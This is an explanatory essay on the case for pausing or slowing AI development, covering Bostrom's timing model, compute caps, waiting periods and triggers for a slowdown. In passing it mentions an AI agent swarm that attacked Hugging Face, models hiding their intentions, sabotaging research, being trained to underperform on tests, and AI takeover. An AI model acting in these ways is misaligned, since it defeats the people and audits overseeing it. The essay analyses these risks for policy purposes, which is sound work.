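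Nobody has measured the danger that a pause in AI development is meant to prevent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do serious things their developers never intended, but it is far from enough evidence to estimate the probability of extinction.

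The benefit of a pause is just as hard to estimate. Gan estimated that a one-year pause would lower the risk by 4.7 points, assuming that nobody learns anything during it. If safety researchers learn about twice as fast as usual during the pause, and everything they learn stays useful, the risk falls by about 60 points from a starting level of 75%. If half of their knowledge goes out of date as AI advances, it falls by about 44 points.

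Some of that benefit may be available without a pause. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research without delaying anything. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. Customers get worse service, but a pause is worthwhile only if it does better than both this option and business as usual.

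### Would the work move elsewhere?

If only some developers pause, others may build superintelligence first. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company builds it first and 40% if a careless rival does. The careful company is 90% likely to be first, so the overall risk is 22%. Pausing for a year lets the careful company cut its risk to 15%. But if the pause raises the rival's chance of being first from 10% to 40%, the overall risk rises to 25%. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of being first stays below 28%.

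The American lead over China in AI research is only a few months, about the same as the gaps between the leading American companies. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are also only months behind the leaders. No government can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. But followers learn partly by training on the leaders' models or stealing their methods, so a pause by the leaders would slow the followers somewhat too.

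*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow AI development despite its short lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, takes the safety case for slowing as given.

More chips let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. In this estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If the American company gave up its lead, it could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security.

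The United States has an even larger advantage in running AI workers. If China has one unit of computing power, the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run AI workers and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

Slowing down might also delay progress less than it seems to. Forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. A lead is worth little if a rival can quickly erase it by stealing the models, and American companies are not on course to protect theirs against a foreign state. Slower development would give them time to improve their security.

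Parrack considers three objections. First, China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 times as much computing power as a pooled Chinese project but, by the square-root rule, would do research only about a third faster. Second, American export controls on chips might fail, which would shrink the nine-to-one ratio. Third, the United States might accidentally let China pull ahead, which would be hardest to avoid if China kept its best models secret.

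The argument is much stronger for slowing AI research than for stopping it. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running research below full speed while companies continue to deploy AI. A large stock of chips can help slowed research keep up with a rival's, but it can only help stopped research catch up after it resumes.

A pause that China joined would avoid most of this problem. But China's first reaction to the American companies' plan to pace the frontier was to call it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China was responding to a proposal from its competitors, and its reaction doesn't show what it would accept in a treaty that bound both sides.

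### Bostrom's case against waiting long

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence went well, it might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so each year of delay could also mean deaths that it would have prevented.

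The paper asks what would be best for people who are alive today, leaving out future generations. It assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

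(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

In practice, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's model weighs the deaths during the wait against the fall in risk. Solving it gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

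Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth every year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years.

The table gives the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
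|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but the figure used here is about 31.4 years. A reader of the online version worked out this correction, and the formula gives the same result.

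Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting achieves little while people die.

Some of the answers depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. For someone who values each future year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

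Even Bostrom's model supports a pause between finishing a system and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest in that period, when developers can study the finished system, so he favors building it quickly and then slowing down. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in that version is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

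Self-interest would also lead people to disagree about timing. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on Bostrom's reasoning they should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

### What the timing model leaves out

The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths a year. The real number, by Bostrom's own figure, is 62 million, because most people alive today are fairly young and won't die soon.

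This error changes the result for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth every year. Another year of safety work cuts the risk by two percentage points. In the model, the loss from deaths during that year is almost exactly as large, which is why the best delay is only eight months. At the real death rate, the loss is about 0.6 points, and waiting stays worthwhile for several years. The error matters less for waits of several decades, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

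The length of the delay also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. For a 50% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the formula gives a delay of 9.4 years under that assumption, but about 19.5 years if superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60.

The strongest objections concern future generations. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that the paper's conclusion follows from its starting point, because anyone who is indifferent to human extinction as long as the people alive now do well will accept enormous gambles for a longer life. Habryka doubts that voters or governments think this way. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit added that living people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, as well as longer lives for themselves, and that they should be asked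 before the gamble is taken, as a surgeon would ask a patient before operating.

Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view among several and did not endorse it as the right one overall. He had shown in 2003 that under a different view, which counts all possible future people, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Most people probably fall between those positions, and even a small concern for future generations changes the answer a great deal. One commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. If the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth with each year of delay, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay cuts life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk from 18.6% to about 6%.

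In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, should be in more of a hurry than most people by Bostrom's reasoning, but he fears that AI could kill him before he is 65.

Medicine could also improve during a pause, because researchers would still have today's AI and might develop narrower systems for biology. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source would make longer delays reasonable. A pause would delay the medical progress that depends on stronger, more general systems, but it is unclear how much progress that is.

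### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an open-ended legal restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years. He was unsure about a brief pause but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. Governments could impose an indefinite pause by banning advanced AI outright, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or setting safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

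His main example of an extended pause is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power. Germany announced a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and it became part of a complete phase-out. But Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended its reactors' operating lives only in 2010, so the moratorium was partly a return to an older policy.

Other pauses have been temporary. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on some DNA experiments, and after three years the United States ended its 2014 pause in funding for research that makes certain viruses more dangerous. Barnett counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as one that became permanent, although it collapsed in 1961.

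A pause in AI development could be hard to end. If officials demanded proof of safety, a model that might be hiding its intentions could never pass. A longer pause would also build up a larger overhang, which would make officials more nervous about lifting it. Bostrom adds that people in power are usually neither very old nor very sick, so whoever is in charge may always have a personal reason to wait a little longer. A pause may also last without a law. If a short one scared investors away for good, as wolajacy fears, superintelligence might never arrive.

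Enforcement would also get harder every year as chips and algorithms improved. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel that out in about a decade. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades might require a worldwide police state.

That conclusion is plausible for a very long pause but not for a short one. Governments already restrict nuclear material without such a state, and the largest data centres are hard to hide, so a pause of a few years could rely on monitoring those sites. Monitoring them would no longer be enough once a dangerous model could run on a home computer.

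### Restraint and its dangers

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, takes these dangers seriously and still supports restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) begins by arguing that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that humanity may not survive if there isn't enough of it. He argues that people who admit this could happen but refuse ever to slow down have in effect accepted dying if time runs short.

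Carlsmith's strongest claim is that governments should develop the ability to restrain AI, which he calls "building the brakes". Developing this ability has much smaller downsides than using it. If evidence of danger appears later, a government can act on it only if it can monitor chips and stop large training runs. Such controls are more practical for AI than for most software because AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips from a small group of suppliers.

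He worries most that an international pause would concentrate power. A treaty that only stopped development would be fairly simple, but one that let safety research continue and approved stronger models when they were ready would need an institution to judge them. Members might have to share their algorithms with it, and a very small group could end up controlling AI development. He also fears that democracies might make unwise concessions to authoritarian states, and that a badly run pause could produce a backlash without making anyone safer.

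Who imposes the pause affects which of these dangers is greatest. As *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains, a leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions without new authority, but its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Given today's gaps between companies, that might take only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for military work would move research into secret programmes. A worldwide ban would do the most to prevent displacement because it would leave fewer places for the work to go, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent.

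Bostrom also warns about pausing too early. If nothing bad happens, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

### How the answer changes with the numbers

A rough count of lives helps clarify the disagreement. In a world of about 8 billion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Delaying advanced AI by a year would lead to additional deaths, equal to whatever share of the 62 million deaths each year the AI would eventually have prevented.

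The table gives the net effect of a one-year pause, in millions of lives. A plus sign means the pause prevents more deaths than it causes.

| Effect of the pause on the risk of extinction | AI would prevent 1% of deaths | AI would prevent 10% of deaths | AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5 points | +399 | +394 | +338 |
| Falls by 1 point | +79 | +74 | +18 |
| Falls by 0.1 points | +7 | +2 | −54 |
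| No change | −1 | −6 | −62 |
| Rises by 1 point | −81 | −86 | −142 |

If AI would prevent every death, a one-year pause has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it would prevent one death in ten, 0.08 points is enough. Gan's estimates for a one-year pause, from 4.7 to about 60 points, are far higher, but they assume a 75% chance of catastrophe and leave out the possibility that a careless rival takes the lead. In the earlier example with the careless rival, the risk rose by three points. That equals 240 million expected deaths, nearly four times as many as a year of delay would cause even if AI would prevent every death.

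The result changes for a pause lasting decades, which MIRI thinks safety might require. At today's death rate, a 20-year pause would result in up to 1.24 billion deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by as much as 15.5 percentage points to be justified. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could not justify that pause even if it removed the risk completely, but at Irving's estimate of 50%, removing about a third of the risk would be enough.

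This count gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at nine. It excludes benefits other than longer lives, such as higher incomes, and everyone not yet born. About 130 million children are born each year, so including those expected over the next 60 years would roughly double the number of people lost in an extinction and halve the risk reduction a pause needs to achieve.

Other threats to humanity count against a pause, because a superintelligence that went well might remove them. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction only if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks. For example, if engineered diseases had a 0.5% chance of ending humanity each year until superintelligence arrived, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk from AI by at least half a percentage point to avoid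 raising the total risk. Today's AI may be making such diseases easier to create, and it would stay in use during a pause.

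## Which ways of slowing AI development are least likely to backfire?

The measure least likely to backfire is a short wait before a company may use a new model to build the next one, but it would delay dangerous AI by only weeks or months. A cap on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable could delay it by about a year, if auditors can enforce the cap. Both measures let companies keep serving customers and doing safety research. A ban on new data centres looks much riskier, because it would hold back those activities too and push construction abroad.

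### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI research, according to IFP, an American policy research group. Amodei published a plan in September. He worried that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, democracies to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. He said pacing did not mean halting training.

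Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly supported him, according to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the warnings as "negative forces". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the companies also had a selfish motive, because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

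Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, let the evaluators in, and wait before using a much more capable model in AI research. The government could also block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Anthropic began testing a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law. According to Parekh, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

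Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want AI development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a company on track to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass laws stricter than the federal one, but calls even Anthropic's highest safety standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

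### How much time each measure would gain

The table gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI will advance as it takes over more of the research.

| Measure | What it delays | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
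| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | A runaway acceleration in AI progress | about 1 year |

The delays from waiting periods are short because research carries on with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that the new model would have finished in 40 days, so it loses only 20 days. Over six generations of models, the loss is 120 days. In general:

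Delay per generation = length of wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If each new model tripled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay progress by 40 days per generation instead of 20. The rule therefore slows progress most when AI is accelerating fastest. The AI Futures Project thinks this might make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will ever accelerate sharply, since they should expect it to have little effect.

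Häggström calculates that six 14-day waits would gain 84 days, on the generous assumption that nothing useful happens during them. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allow for continued research and find that a 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their 126-day estimate for a 60-day rule is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate for white-collar work, but both come from the same model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

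All these figures are very uncertain. Those for the 60 to 90 day wait rest on assumptions that Lifland calls generous, and a real law might start later than January 2027 or cover only large advances. The figure for the 15% cap also assumes a January 2027 start, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes that figure as a rough estimate.

A simple check suggests that a year is at least plausible. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that isn't holding back devotes about 66% of its compute to making AI more capable. Cutting this to 15% would leave less than a quarter as much compute for that work. By the square-root rule that Parrack used to compare American and Chinese companies, research would then run at a little under half its former speed, so a year's work would take about two years.

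### A full training pause

The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a complete pause by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve customers and to leave any surplus idle. Any training run would then break the rule, so auditors wouldn't have to judge its purpose. Customers would keep the models they already had.

A company could prepare for a pause by generating large amounts of training data to use afterwards. During the pause, its staff could also keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute, which would leave more for later. The AI Futures Project treats a pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets some training resume. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

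### A waiting period for new models

A waiting period stops a company from using its newest model for AI research but lets it keep training and selling models. Customers could therefore get a model before its developer's researchers do, the reverse of the usual order. The delay would give the public more warning of what AI can do and postpone the point at which a new model could sabotage research or pass on its goals to its successor.

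The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait than Amodei does, perhaps nine months. The rule covers only research on AI, so even a wait that long need not delay a model's use in medicine.

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Amodei's rule applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose the law defined that as a 20% improvement. A company that released four models, each 5% better than the last, could use each one immediately, even though the fourth would be about 22% better than the model it started with. Comparing every new model with the best one that has completed its wait would prevent this.

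Exemptions create another loophole. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model immediately for safety and security research, some of which also helps make models more capable. If a company sells a model during the wait, a rival could use it for AI research from the first day, unless the law covers any use of a new model and not just its maker's.

### A cap on research compute

A cap would limit how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable. This work includes training better models, testing new algorithms, producing training data and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company could use the rest of its compute for safety research or to serve customers, so it could keep earning money from its chips.

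Larsen and Dean want companies to log and classify every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Each report would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities. The same logs could show whether a company was obeying a waiting period.

A company could still cheat by mislabelling its research or using outside compute that the logs don't cover. It might pay another firm to generate training data, or train on its own customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method couldn't withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could secretly use 21% for research,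 40% more than the rule allows.

The AI Futures Project also suggests a way to avoid some of the arguments about what counts as safety research. The government would require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety, perhaps 25%, and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but have to share the benefits with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

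A cap set as a percentage also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute quadruples in a year, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, almost as much as the company in the example was using for capability research before the cap. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a firmer limit, such as 10% of what a company spent on compute at the end of 2026.

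### A tax

A government could make AI research above a certain level more expensive instead of forbidding it. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies as options but doesn't propose a rate.

Suppose a 50% tax raised the cost of $10 billion of research compute to $15 billion. A company worried about falling behind might pay the tax and do the same amount of research, while another might cut its research by a third to keep the bill at $10 billion. The government therefore couldn't know in advance how much delay the tax would cause. It would also need the same logs and definitions as for a cap, since companies could lower their tax by calling their research something else.

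A tax has the advantage that it can rise and fall gradually. Nothing becomes illegal on a particular day, so companies would have less reason to rush beforehand, and the government could lower the rate in small steps instead of letting every company resume work at once.

### Data centre moratoria

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would stop data centre construction in the United States. Existing data centres would keep running, so companies could still train models and improve algorithms.

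The main advantage of a moratorium on building data centers is that large building sites are hard to hide. It would also stop part of an overhang from forming. But it would affect hospitals and shops that use AI as much as the companies that develop it. A developer short of compute might even shift chips from its customers to its research, which is the opposite of what a cap is meant to achieve.

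Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that the chips, money and talented people would eventually move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by restricting chip exports, but Leicht points out that supply chains can move and other countries already have their own chips. A treaty could close these gaps, but a single country that refused to join could become a haven for AI developers. Leicht expects politicians to pass the popular domestic ban first and leave the treaty for later. IFP objects that a ban would also deprive people of computing power they could use to solve other problems, and wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America.

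The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sympathised with its sponsors' concerns, but Leicht reports that moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the whole idea within hours. IFP's report, which includes evidence from August 2026, still describes a data centre ban as a proposal.

### Would companies rush or stockpile?

The table compares how each measure might backfire. The entries are inferences from how the rules would work, because Anthropic's small trials have produced hardly any evidence yet.

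| Measure | Early action | Displacement | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training pause | Companies rush to finish training runs and generate data | Large, to any developer the pause doesn't cover | Potentially large |
| Waiting period | Companies rush to finish models before the rule starts | Small, since research continues with older models | No more than the length of the wait |
| Cap on research compute | Companies do planned experiments early | Moderate, to rented or mislabelled compute | Large if the cap ends in one day |
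| Data centre moratorium | Builders start work before the deadline | Large, to other countries | Slow, because construction takes years |
| Tax | Little if the rate rises gradually | Moderate, to places without the tax | Small if the rate falls gradually |

There is no direct evidence that AI companies would rush to train models before a rule took effect, but people in other fields have hurried to beat deadlines. Chinese couples rushed to divorce before the 30-day wait began, and the United States hurried through nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium. A large training run would be harder to rush than a divorce filing, because it takes far longer and needs chips that companies are mostly using already. With a few months' notice, a company could probably move some chips from serving customers to training, but it couldn't fit a year's research into that time.

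Anthropic's trials can't settle this. The company announced nothing in advance that outsiders could react to, and chose the timing itself.

A government could remove most of the incentive to rush by choosing a cut-off date in the past. Westover suggests, among other options, banning AI research that uses any model made after January 2026. Companies couldn't rush to finish a model before a date that had already passed, although they could still use their newest models heavily until the ban took effect.

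Stockpiling during a waiting period is a limited problem because each model has its own wait. A company could train several models while the first one waited, but they would still enter use at their usual intervals, only later. The company could start using all the waiting models at once only if the government abolished the rule. That would release up to 60 days' worth of new models if the wait were 60 days, and far more if it were nine months.

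### What should trigger a slowdown?

The simplest trigger is a date. A waiting period, for instance, starts when a model finishes training, so auditors mainly need to know when that happened and what the company used the model for afterwards. Companies might dispute when training finished, since they often keep improving a model, but that date is easier to check than whether the model is dangerous.

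A capability threshold would restrict companies only once AI could do something specific. IFP favours this approach, partly because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on what to do if it reached a given capability. Someone who thinks the threshold is decades away loses little by accepting it.

A rule that takes effect when AI progress speeds up would be difficult to apply because progress is difficult to measure. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests showed its recent Mythos models improving faster than the previous trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Whether the rule took effect might therefore have depended on whose tests the government used. Companies could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested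 tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appeared.

A third kind of trigger is a safety requirement, under which a company must stop unless it can show that its model is safe. Amodei wants the law to include a version of this. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so the decision would depend on disputed judgements made under pressure to let companies continue. Unsafe models could then get official approval. The same uncertainty could lead a cautious regulator to stop development for too long.

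Westover also thinks the requirement would take effect too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model or the methods behind it before the company released anything. And if test results could halt a company's work, the company would have a reason to avoid tests in which its models might misbehave.

A risk limit would require very precise estimates, as the AI Futures Project's own example shows. In it, for 18 months, three companies each have a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over those 54 company-months, the total risk is about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If assessors mistook a monthly risk of 2% for 1%, the true total would be about 66%. Assessors have no record of past takeovers to check such estimates against.

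Even so, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that a well-run risk limit would be ideal, because it would slow development only when that reduced the danger. Unlike a cap or a fixed wait, it would also reward a company for making its models safer. The dispute is mainly about what governments could do now, and Westover has the stronger case there, since auditors can already count chips and check dates but can't yet measure the risk of a takeover.

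*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) proposes combining resource limits, safety requirements and speed limits in sequence. Leicht warns that if nobody prepares these tools, frightened politicians will use blunt ones, such as shutting down a company or two.

### What should end it?

Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run in January 2027 but says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which is evidence of work done but doesn't show how many serious problems remain. A better condition for restarting would be passing a test that outside experts set in advance, such as preventing the theft of a model in a simulated attack.

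A waiting period has the clearest end, because each model's wait finishes on a known date. Lifting a cap takes more planning, because a company that could go from 15% to 66% overnight would more than quadruple its research compute. Raising the limit by five percentage points every two months would spread that increase over nearly two years, and officials could stop raising it if tests showed progress getting out of control. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on a longer-lasting system.

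People also disagree about whether a slowdown might never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks this is unlikely because people won't forget about a technology that could benefit them so much. The worry wolajacy raises about losing investors applies much more to a complete pause or a construction ban than to a cap, because under a cap companies could still earn money from most of their chips.
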